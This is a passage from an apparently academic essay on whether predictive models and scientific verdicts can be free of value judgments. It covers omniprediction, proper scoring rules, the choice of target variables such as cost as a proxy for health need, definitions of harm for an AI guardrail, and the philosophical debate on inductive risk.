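Early omnipredictors needed a great deal of data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) reports that the amount required by the 2023 procedure grew as the tenth power of 1/δ, where δ is the error, so halving the error took about a thousand times as much data. The paper's own method needs four times as much, the same as for a single known loss. Leaving aside minor factors, engineers can serve a very broad class of users with the amount of data needed to serve one.

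The saving comes from asking for less than full calibration. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that multicalibration is strictly harder to learn than omniprediction, and Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, worked out the cost of the standard in between, which combines ordinary calibration with multiaccuracy. These are the rates when the set of tests is of moderate size:

| Guarantee, with error at most ε | Data needed grows as | Factor for halving the error |
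|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction | 1/ε² | 4 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, random forecasts allowed | 1/ε^(5/2) | 5.7 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, fixed forecasts | 1/ε^(8/3) | 6.3 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8 |

Until 2026, the most data-efficient general methods produced predictors whose outputs were partly random, so two patients with identical records could receive different probabilities. This randomness makes a predictor hard to audit and is an odd property in a fairness standard. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, removed it from both multicalibration and omniprediction with almost no increase in data.

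However, an omnipredictor need not be fair to groups or even right on average. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a population in which half the people will fall ill, but no rule in C can predict which half better than chance. A forecast of 1/2 for everybody is then an omnipredictor. Raising the forecast to 1 for those who will fall ill, and leaving it at 1/2 for the rest, only moves forecasts towards the truth, so no user's expected loss goes up and the result is still an omnipredictor. But its average forecast is 0.75, so a hospital that added up the forecasts to plan its beds would prepare for 50% more patients than it will get.

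So a predictor can be good enough for every user's decisions, by the standard of C, while its probabilities are badly wrong. This matters to the separation claim because people also use forecasts to plan, compare groups and check the forecaster. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a stronger guarantee avoids the problem. It requires each user's advantage over each rival to be about the same in the simulated world as in the real one. Under mild conditions, a predictor that meets this requirement must also satisfy forms of both calibration and multiaccuracy, so users can take its forecasts more literally.

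### Whose decisions a scoring rule rewards

Most engineers don't train omnipredictors. They minimise one proper scoring rule, usually log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Every such rule involves a choice about users, as the statistician Mark Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). He proved that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses of users with different thresholds:

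S(q, y) = ∫ w(t) × L_t(q, y) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

Here q is the forecast and L_t is the loss of a user with threshold t who trusts it. As before, she loses t if she treats a healthy patient and 1 − t if she fails to treat a sick one. The nonnegative weight w(t) sets how much her losses count.

Squared error gives every threshold the same weight, w(t) = 2. If a patient with a forecast of 0.2 turns out to be ill, every user with a threshold t above 0.2 has waited, and each loses 1 − t. These losses add up to 0.32, and multiplying by the weight of 2 gives 0.64, which is the squared error, (0.2 − 1)². Log loss has the weight w(t) = 1 / (t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. Under log loss, a user with a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 0.5.

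If a model can represent the true probabilities, the weights that the training loss gives to different errors make no difference in the end, because the true probabilities minimise every user's loss. The weights matter when the model can't represent those probabilities. Suppose three groups of equal size have risks of 0.01, 0.11 and 0.23, and a small model can produce only two different forecasts, so it has to merge two of the groups. Training on squared error merges the two groups with the closest risks and gives forecasts of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.23. Training on log loss gives 0.01, 0.17 and 0.17, because log loss puts more weight on the difference between 0.01 and 0.11 than on the difference between 0.11 and 0.23.

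Both models are calibrated. With the log-loss model, a user with a threshold of 0.03 treats exactly the right people, but a user with a threshold of 0.2 treats nobody and misses the group whose probability is 0.23. With the squared-error model, the user with the 0.2 threshold treats the right people, but the user with the 0.03 threshold needlessly treats the group whose probability is 0.01. By choosing the loss function, the developer determined which user would make good decisions, perhaps without considering either of them.

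Squared error and log loss can also rank real forecasting systems in opposite orders. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports such a case and finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to another. One response is to choose the weights openly. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) responds to a complaint from medical statisticians that squared error counts thresholds no clinician would use. It offers versions of squared error and log loss that average only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. For the ovarian tumour model, one could use the 5% to 40% that clinicians named. Choosing the range puts a value judgment inside the scoring rule, but the model's users can see it and argue about it.

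### Is log loss neutral?

Schervish's result bears on LawZero's contrast between an ordinary classifier and one that gives one class double weight. The ordinary classifier maximises log likelihood, which is the same as minimising log loss, and Fornasiere and colleagues call that objective "a natural consequence of making observations".

There is a good case for treating the two differently. The likelihood is the probability the model gave to the observed data, and its definition doesn't refer to any user or cost. With three or more possible outcomes, log loss is also the only smooth proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. Most importantly, forecasting the true probability minimises log loss on average. If disease cases count double, the forecast that minimises the loss for a patient whose true risk is p becomes 2p / (1 + p). A patient with a true risk of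 0.2 then gets a forecast of 1/3, and more data brings the model closer to 1/3 instead of correcting the error.

Double weighting is also goal-directed as Fornasiere and colleagues define it, because it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Log loss has no such bias, since swapping the labels "ill" and "healthy" would change nothing in training.

But squared error also treats the two outcomes symmetrically, and the truth minimises it too, yet in the three-group case it produces a different model, which serves different people better. So a loss can be symmetric between outcomes without being neutral between users. The double weight is in one respect a smaller problem, because anyone who knows about it can undo it. A forecast of q corresponds to a true risk of q / (2 − q), so a forecast of 1/3 means a true risk of 0.2. But the user with a threshold of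 0.2 can't recover the distinction that the log-loss model dropped.

Philosophers disagree about whether a scoring rule has to reflect practical concerns. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) uses Schervish's theorem to argue that it does. Levinstein holds that a belief is valuable because of the decisions it will guide, so the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face. If accuracy is valuable in itself, as his opponents hold, a scoring rule could be neutral about practical matters. But this would give log loss little support, because Levinstein reports that those who think a single rule is correct usually choose squared error.

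Fornasiere and colleagues are right that log loss has the correct target and that double weighting moves it. But their example doesn't show that log loss is neutral when the model is too small, or has too little data, to reach that target. This mainly weakens the division-of-labour version of the separation claim, since a developer's choice of loss can determine whose values the forecasts serve well. The motive version is mostly unaffected, because the weights in a scoring rule set how much different errors count. Neither log loss nor double weighting gives a model a reason to prefer that patients be ill or healthy, so the double-weighted classifier is a poor example of a system that cares how the world turns out.

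## Choosing what to predict

An omnipredictor can serve every loss function in a class, but all the functions score predictions of the same outcome, y. If y is a patient's medical bill next year, users can weigh large and small bills however they like, but they can't turn the output into a forecast of illness. Somebody has to choose y before training. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy and has its engineers predict who will miss a payment. The engineers also choose the inputs and the population the predictions cover.

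The categories can reflect values too. Sublime (2024), in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, criticises research that claims to detect "human abnormality" from photographs of faces. The researchers grouped mental illness, personality disorders, autism and criminality under this label. Even if their software sorted faces perfectly, the category would still depend on a value judgement that autistic people and criminals belong together.

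### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to pick candidates. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one tool's inputs, outputs and training target together, which researchers rarely have the chance to do.

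The health systems wanted to know which patients would benefit most from the programme. They assumed these would be the patients who needed the most care, and the software's makers used spending as a proxy for need. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

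Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At each score, they counted the chronic illnesses that were active in the year the score was meant to forecast. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function in Black patients than in White patients with the same score.

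Yet the same scores were well calibrated for spending. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending had to understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder for Black patients to get, even with insurance, and that distrust and doctors' biases also lead them to receive less care.

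The study estimates the effect of a correction in two ways. The first was a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above that percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second was to train three new models on the same inputs with different targets. The table shows what share of each outcome the top 3% of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black. Black patients made up about 12% of the whole sample.

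| Training target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic illnesses | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The patients selected by the model trained on illness had almost as much avoidable cost as those selected by the model trained on total costs, and nearly twice as many of them were Black. A developer could have justified choosing any of the three models on predictive performance alone.

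Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but they did little to correct the under-enrolment of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. A random draw from patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest patients at each score would have given 26.9%. This weakens the division-of-labour version of the separation claim, because the choice of target had shaped the outcome before doctors reviewed any patients.

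The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this kind are fixable. But a count of chronic illnesses is also a stand-in for health, because it gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as kidney failure. Choosing the new target still required a judgment about what the programme is for, although it was a better judgment than the one behind the old target.

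### How a goal becomes a target

Predicting cost was normal practice in the industry. Insurers record spending precisely, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Passi and Barocas (2019) show in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* how a team can arrive at a target this way without anyone deciding that it is the right one.

One of them spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American company. They describe a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car and sells those details to dealers. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. After some disagreement, the staff decided that a good lead was a customer the dealer could finance, so the task was to match each customer with the dealer most likely to finance them.

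But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. It had scores for about a tenth of its customers, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that approval became much more likely above a score of 500, so the team tried to predict which customers were above 500. At best, the models did slightly better than a coin toss, and the company halted the project.

Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, in which quality became financeability, then dealers' decisions, and finally a credit score. Matching customers to dealers would have given most customers some chance of reaching a dealer, but would have repeated any biases the dealers already had. The cut-off at 500 would have removed everyone below it, including people dealers had financed in the past, but might have sent dealers some customers they would otherwise have overlooked. Which approach is fairer depends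 on whether borrowers' chances or dealers' prejudices matter more, a question the team never discussed. The team chose according to the available data and the price of buying more, and a business analyst later attributed the failure to difficulty distinguishing scores above 500 from those below it.

So people made the value judgment here, as the separation claim requires, but they made it without noticing.

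### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples, studied eight in detail and raised seven objections to each.

Two of the objections concern the choice of what to predict. First, the target often differs from what people care about. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is meant to identify children at risk of maltreatment, but it predicts foster placement and repeat reports, because nobody has a record of all the children who are mistreated. Second, a forecast of what will happen may not show what to do. Two students may both be likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because he is moving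 to a different city, but counselling can help only the first. In one hospital model, asthma patients had a low risk of readmission because doctors tended to send them to intensive care. If the hospital had relied on that forecast to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

The remaining objections are that populations change, that social outcomes are hard to predict, that errors fall unequally on different groups, that people can't easily appeal, and that they learn to game the system. Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. In their draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate", which would leave developers to justify each one. In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they argue that predictive optimization fails on its own terms.

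Jon Kleinberg and colleagues defended the opposite view in 2015. They argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain and requires only a good forecast. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which is futile if the patient dies within months. They estimated that replacing the riskiest 10% of recipients with lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations and postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that about 80% of these decisions would be wrong, but that figure counts both errors as equally bad. If a futile operation is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a postponed one, the policy does more good than harm. Their better objection is that patients differ in how much they value the surgery and how much risk they would accept, and the model provides no way to learn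 these preferences.

Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang have defended prediction by comparing it with bureaucratic rules. Officials who write eligibility rules rarely state their goals precisely or test whether the rules achieve them, and organised groups can lobby for a category of their own. With prediction, designers at least have to write down a target variable. Wang and colleagues respond with the example of early COVID-19 vaccine distribution in the United States. Health workers were given priority partly because they were at high risk and partly because people thought they deserved it. A ranking by predicted risk of death would have left out the second reason. Choosing to allocate by prediction at all therefore involves a judgment that outcomes are what matter.

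Prediction may also divert money from better uses. Over half of American public schools use software to predict which students will drop out. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Juan Carlos Perdomo, 2023) compares the benefits of improving such predictions and of expanding help, for instance by hiring more counsellors. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a model by Shirali and colleagues in which aid aimed at individuals works better than aid to whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

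The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the draft. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems because their effects were severe and widespread, and took some of their evidence from similar systems, so their study is weak evidence about the other 39. The repair that Obermeyer and colleagues describe also shows that developers can greatly reduce at least one of the seven faults.

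### Words that describe and evaluate

A new label can bring a forecast closer to what people care about if they agree on what that is. People find it harder to agree about words like "cruel", "healthy" and "harmful", which both describe and evaluate, and which philosophers call thick concepts. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is a thick concept, and that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) therefore depend on what people consider valuable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must make coffee in an ordinary American home. Two forecasters could agree on everything machines will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether that counts as AGI.

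The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that nobody can divide such concepts into a factual part and an evaluative part. He challenged those who disagree to state the factual part of "cruel" without using that word or a synonym. "Causing great suffering" doesn't work, because surgeons caused great suffering before anaesthetics, and most were not cruel. Conversely, someone who deliberately keeps a gifted young person from developing her talent may be cruel even if the young person never feels any pain. John McDowell had similarly argued that a person with no sense of why people condemn cruelty couldn't reliably apply the word to new cases.

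Other philosophers, including R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn, hold that a thick term combines a neutral description with an attitude. On this view, Putnam's challenge proves little, because "game" is also hard to define in other words, yet it isn't partly evaluative. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009 that a thick concept may specify only a general kind of property, while the speaker's values determine which properties of that kind count. This does separate description from evaluation, but it doesn't help a neutral forecaster much, since she would still need someone's values to know which acts the word covers.

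A classifier trained on examples that people have labelled "cruel" predicts what those people would call cruel. It can apply the word to new cases without condemning anything, but what it predicts still depends on the labellers' attitudes.

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova has an account that doesn't depend on who is right about this. She calls a claim mixed if it states an empirical relationship between variables and the definition of at least one of them presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example. Researchers can test it, but first they must decide whether well-being is pleasure, satisfaction with one's life or something else. Alexandrova wants science to keep such claims, because people need to know what makes lives go well. But researchers may impose their own values or rely on values without noticing. She recommends that they state their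 value judgments openly, check whether they are controversial, and consult the people affected.

### Will this action cause harm?

This question matters for AI because LawZero's proposed guardrail would ask it about the actions of other systems. Suppose a woman can walk 400 metres. Without an operation, she will be able to walk only 200 metres in a year's time. With it, she has a 0.6 probability of walking 500 metres, a 0.3 probability of walking 300 and a 0.1 probability of walking 100. The operation will also leave a wound and several days of pain. Everyone accepts this forecast. The probability of harm still depends on what harm is, and each of these definitions has defenders among philosophers:

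| The operation harms her if it | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| leaves her worse off than she would have been without it | 0.1 |
| leaves her worse off than she was before | 0.4 |
| puts her in a bad state, such as injury or pain, whatever good follows | 1 |

A guardrail that blocked any action with a probability of harm above 0.2 would allow the operation under the first definition and forbid it under the other two. The first definition also leaves open what "without it" means. If physiotherapy would keep her at 350 metres and is the right comparison, the probability of harm rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

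Hare and Blackburn's view fits the table well, since each row gives a neutral description whose probability a machine can estimate without approving or disapproving of anything. Putnam's argument applies when someone has to choose a row. Every definition has awkward cases. Under the first, a poisoner does no harm if someone else would have killed the victim that night anyway. Under the second, a doctor causes harm when she slows a decline but can't stop it, and under the third, every vaccination is a harm. Anyone who tries to repair these definitions has to judge which events are worth preventing. "The operation has a 0.4 probability of causing harm" is therefore a mixed claim in Alexandrova's sense. It can be tested only after someone has chosen a definition of harm, and no test can settle that choice.

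Even a precisely defined target can be impossible to check. Suppose half of patients die with a drug and half die without it. The drug may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have saved half the patients and killed the other half. On the first definition, the probability that it harms a given patient could be anything from 0 to 0.5. A trial can't narrow this range by comparing death rates, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it.

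### When the question is fixed

The standard defence of the separation claim is that people choose which question to ask based on their values, but once the question is fixed, its answer doesn't depend on those values. Ernest Nagel gave a version of this defence in 1961. He argued that a physiologist who finds that an animal is anaemic is judging how far a condition is present, which is separate from judging whether anaemia is bad.

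This works for the ovarian tumour model, because a pathology report settles whether a tumour was malignant. It even works for the health software, whose spending forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. The error was the further claim that patients with higher scores needed more care.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), a model's test scores can show how well it will predict the same target in new cases from the same population, but any wider conclusion needs extra assumptions. For the health software, the extra assumption was that patients with equal costs have equal needs. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this assumption and showed that it was false, but they first had to choose a measure of need.

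The defence therefore needs a target that people can measure and agree on. Crime fails the first condition when arrests are used as a proxy for it. If the police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, the training and test data contain the same error, and Passi and Barocas point out that the model's test results then won't reveal it. Harm often fails the second condition. Each row of the table has a content-neutral answer, but the user's question does not, so the content version of the separation claim holds for the distances but not for the word.

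The component version has a different problem. If a hospital has a cost predictor with a separate input for values, and later decides that it cares about health instead, changing that input won't be enough. The hospital would have to retrain the predictor on new labels.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone reject the defence even for fixed targets. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), they argue that predictive models must meet their own standards of justice, separate from those for the decisions people make with them, and that engineers are responsible for this. The example of the three risk groups partly supports them, since two calibrated models of the same disease served different users well. But this concerns which model to build, and doesn't make "this patient has a 0.2 probability of disease" a value judgment.

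A forecast for a single surgical operation can stay neutral if the machine reports the walking distances and days of pain and the patient decides whether the risk is worth taking. A guardrail that screens thousands of actions an hour can't leave each decision to the person affected, so it needs a definition of harm in advance. Whoever supplies that definition makes a value judgment that applies to every action the guardrail checks.

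## From a probability to a verdict

Even with an agreed definition of harm, a guardrail has to decide whether to allow or block each action using only a probability. Many AI systems have to make this kind of decision. A spam filter has to put each message in the inbox or the spam folder, and a moderation tool has to label a post "safe" or hold it back. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether anyone can get from a probability to a verdict without a value judgment. They call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", and its seriousness depends on the consequences of the error.

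### Rudner's argument

The classic statement is six pages long. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside the familiar points that scientists use values to choose their problems and that they have ordinary human biases. Opponents could reply that the choice of problem comes before the science and that bias is a failure of it. He wanted to show that value judgments belong to scientific reasoning even when scientists do it well. His argument runs as follows:

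1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

His examples were a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. Suppose passing a lethal drug would be 999 times as bad as scrapping a harmless one. By the threshold rule, an inspector should pass the drug only if the probability that it is harmless is above 0.999. If passing faulty buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, the threshold is 0.8. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction,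 and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

It is hard to deny that evidence is always incomplete. The threshold rule implies that how much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, at least when accepting a hypothesis means acting on it. The argument's weak point is the claim that scientists accept hypotheses at all.

### Jeffrey's reply

Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. Whether that is probable enough depends on who will receive the vaccine, which isn't part of the hypothesis. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) imagined a physician who wants to inoculate children and a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both of them, her decision will be wrong for one. Using the strictest standard doesn't help,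 because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey therefore proposed that she give both the same probability and let them decide. Omnipredictors are a mathematical version of this proposal, with the physician and the vet as two loss functions.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that determining that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that it isn't a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about a probability. He admitted that Rudner's objection and several other difficulties "may be fatal" to his own view. One is that textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them. But he thought none of these difficulties could save the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

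Some of Rudner's defenders think Jeffrey's answer starts an infinite regress, since each probability would need another probability that it is correct. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* replies that the regress is short in practice. Researchers estimate the probability of the hypothesis, consider how far they trust their statistical assumptions and data, and then stop. Anyone who decides by expected utility also has a simpler reply. If a doctor thinks a patient's risk of disease is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, her probability that the patient has the disease is 0.2, and that is the only probability she needs to choose between treating and waiting. She doesn't have to accept either figure. Her doubt about which is right matters only if she can reduce it, for example by ordering another test.

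So the rejoinder fails against someone who merely has a probability. It is stronger against someone who publishes one, because publishing is an action others will rely on. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that the original argument was flawed, and completes the rejoinder by distinguishing private from public decisions. *Inductive risk* (2022) also takes an intermediate position. It argues that a perfect Bayesian scientist doesn't have to make value judgments of the kind that would undermine value-free science, but that in some cases she should. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey more fully, and argues that letting values into science in this way is in tension with other principles of scientific ethics.

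### Belief without action

In the early 1960s, the philosopher Isaac Levi agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought they could do so by believing them, with no particular use in mind. A scientist who wants only the truth has no preference about which of the competing hypotheses is true, and considers all errors equally bad.

Statistical tests seem to make this impossible. The significance level of a test is the rate of false alarms it allows, and lowering it makes the test miss more real effects. Levi proposed that a scientist whose result isn't significant should suspend judgment instead of concluding that there is no effect. If she misses a real effect, she hasn't made a mistake, because she hasn't said anything false. The significance level then measures only how cautious she is in her search for truth.

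*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* uses the discovery of the Higgs boson to defend a modified version of this view. Physicists treated a false discovery as worse than a missed one because later research would build on it. That reason is practical, but it didn't require them to weigh anyone's health against money.

Levi's defence is convincing for the Higgs boson, but it is less useful where people act on a result straight away. A spam filter, for example, has no stage at which it classifies a message as spam without acting on it. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt has called the purity that the defence assumes "exaggerated and unrealistic".

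### The dioxin studies

Jeffrey and Levi were concerned with the end of an inquiry, when the evidence has been gathered. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, looked at the choices scientists make before that point. She examined laboratory research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Regulators use such studies to set legal limits. Industry pays for needless regulation if a study overstates the danger, while people are exposed to a poison if it understates it.

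One of these choices is the significance level. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* describes a hypothetical experiment in which 25 of 100 rats given dioxin develop liver tumours, compared with 15 of 100 rats given none. If dioxin had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. Researchers would therefore report that dioxin causes cancer if they used the 5% level, but not if they used the 1% level.

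The tumour count also depends on who reads the slides. Regulators relied heavily on a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. A pathologist reread its slides of female rats' livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings produced different counts. The seven used a new classification system that was meant to be clearer, but they still disagreed and settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review. Hiding the doses from pathologists usually prevents them from favouring one side, but in the Dow study the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, which could reveal which rats had received them. In the invented experiment, reclassifying just four borderline tumours in the dosed group as benign would raise the 4% to about 13%, and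 the result would no longer be significant at either level.

The last choice was how to interpret the results at low doses. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours. There may be a threshold below which dioxin is harmless, or the study may have been too small to detect the harm. In a group of 50 rats, a dose that gave cancer to one in a hundred would add half a tumour on average, which is too few to detect. The same rate in people would mean 10,000 cases per million. Countries that assumed a threshold permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

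Douglas argues that scientists who can foresee the harm from an error ought to consider that harm when they decide how to handle doubtful cases. She doesn't treat values as evidence, so wanting a hypothesis to be true is still no reason to believe it.

*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* replies that the risks taken early in a study add up to the total risk that its conclusion is wrong, so scientists can include them in the final probability. If the pathologists can't estimate their own error rate, they can at least give bounds by counting every borderline slide as malignant and then counting none. This is a good reply if they record which slides were borderline, but if they record only "tumour" or "no tumour", nobody can work out the bounds later.

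### Hedging

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) turns this sort of reply into a general strategy. Betz grants that scientists who have to give a plain answer under uncertainty must make choices that the evidence doesn't settle, but he denies that policy makers need plain answers. Scientists can report how the result varies with the reading of the slides, the model and the significance level, or state what follows if one accepts a particular assumption. Betz goes further than Jeffrey in holding that they don't even need probabilities. His example of good practice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

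A hedged statement can still be useful. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz imagines seismologists who put the chance of a major earthquake at 5%. He thinks they should advise any resident to leave who considers staying through an earthquake at least 20 times as bad as leaving for nothing. Residents then judge for themselves how much worse staying would be, using a threshold the seismologists calculated from the probability. Schurz contrasts this with sounding the all-clear, as in L'Aquila, Italy, where experts stood trial after the 2009 earthquake.

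Betz's critics argue that hedging never removes the choice completely. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. One such trade-off is between being informative and being right. "This dose gives cancer to between none and all of those exposed" is certainly true, but useless. A scientist who makes a narrower claim has to decide how much risk of error the extra information is worth.

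The critics are right about this, but hedging still makes the problem much smaller. A reader who sees a range and knows how the scientists arrived at it can apply her own level of caution. She has to accept the scientists' level of caution if she sees only the word "carcinogenic".

### Verdicts inside a predictive model

A model that outputs 0.2 looks like Jeffrey's ideal scientist, since it can give millions of people a probability each without stating a conclusion. But Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, argues that value judgments about algorithms can't be eliminated. Her example is Nora, a competent job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Different training data, a different loss function or different input features could have led to a different result. A choice that affects the result isn't necessarily a value judgment, though, since a developer may simply choose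 whatever predicts best.

**Data cleaning.** Suppose a team has 1,000 biopsies to train on, of which 150 are clearly malignant, 750 clearly benign and 100 borderline. If the team labels the borderline cases malignant, the model's average forecast will be 0.25. If it labels them benign, the average will be 0.15. Both models are calibrated against their own labels. A patient with the average forecast and a treatment threshold of 0.2 would be treated under the first model but not the second, and she couldn't tell from the forecast that the labeling had made the difference. Deleting the borderline cases as "noisy" improves the test scores, but only because it removes the hard cases from the test as well.

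Douglas makes the same point about the rat slides, and Betz's remedy works here too. The team can train on the share of pathologists who called each slide malignant, or build both models and report a range of 0.15 to 0.25. The component version of the separation claim therefore holds only if developers keep the doubtful cases marked as doubtful. Once those cases have become plain labels, changing the weight given to each kind of error can't undo that.

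The philosopher Koray Karaca argued in 2021 that data alone don't determine which yes-or-no classifier to build, so developers have to use social values to decide how bad each kind of error is. This is right for classifiers, but a developer who follows Elkan's advice can build a probability model first and weigh the errors later.

Ravit Dotan's argument, also from 2021, is based on the "no free lunch" theorem from machine learning and would apply to probability models as well. The theorem shows that all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen, when averaged over every possible pattern the world might follow. Accuracy on past data is therefore not enough to favour one model over another, and Dotan thinks that non-epistemic values are the natural basis for choosing between them. But this average gives worlds in which the past is no guide to the future as much weight as orderly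 ones. People who rely on any forecast already assume that the world is fairly orderly. That assumption goes beyond the data, but it is about how the world is, and people can make it without any view about what is good.

Near-ties in accuracy between models are a more practical problem. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun studied data on criminal defendants in 2020 and found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one could give a different verdict on over 17% of them. Two such models hardly differ in accuracy, but the defendants have good reason to care which one a court uses. A developer who picks one without checking whom each would wrongly flag hasn't obviously endorsed any particular value. Betz makes a similar point about a scientist who settles an open choice by rolling a die. But a developer who knows whom each model would wrongly flag can't attribute her choice to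 accuracy alone. Instead of choosing, she could report how much the models disagree about each person.

Developers also have to decide when they have tested enough. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a test score justifies a prediction about performance on new cases if the test data are independent of the model, drawn at random from the same population as the new cases, and sufficiently numerous. The number needed depends on the conclusion developers want to draw. If a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 such tests, the limit is 0.1%. Three hundred tests may be plenty for a system that recommends films, but even 3,000 may be too few for one that controls an insulin pump.

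A developer can hedge a test result by publishing the number of tests and the limit they imply, but she must either release the product or not. Her claims about the product raise the same issue. Kou distinguishes claims about a model's performance from social claims, such as that it will reduce human moderators' workload, and observes that machine learning papers often give little evidence for the social claims. Following Douglas, he treats making a social claim as an action with consequences, because people adopt systems because of such claims.

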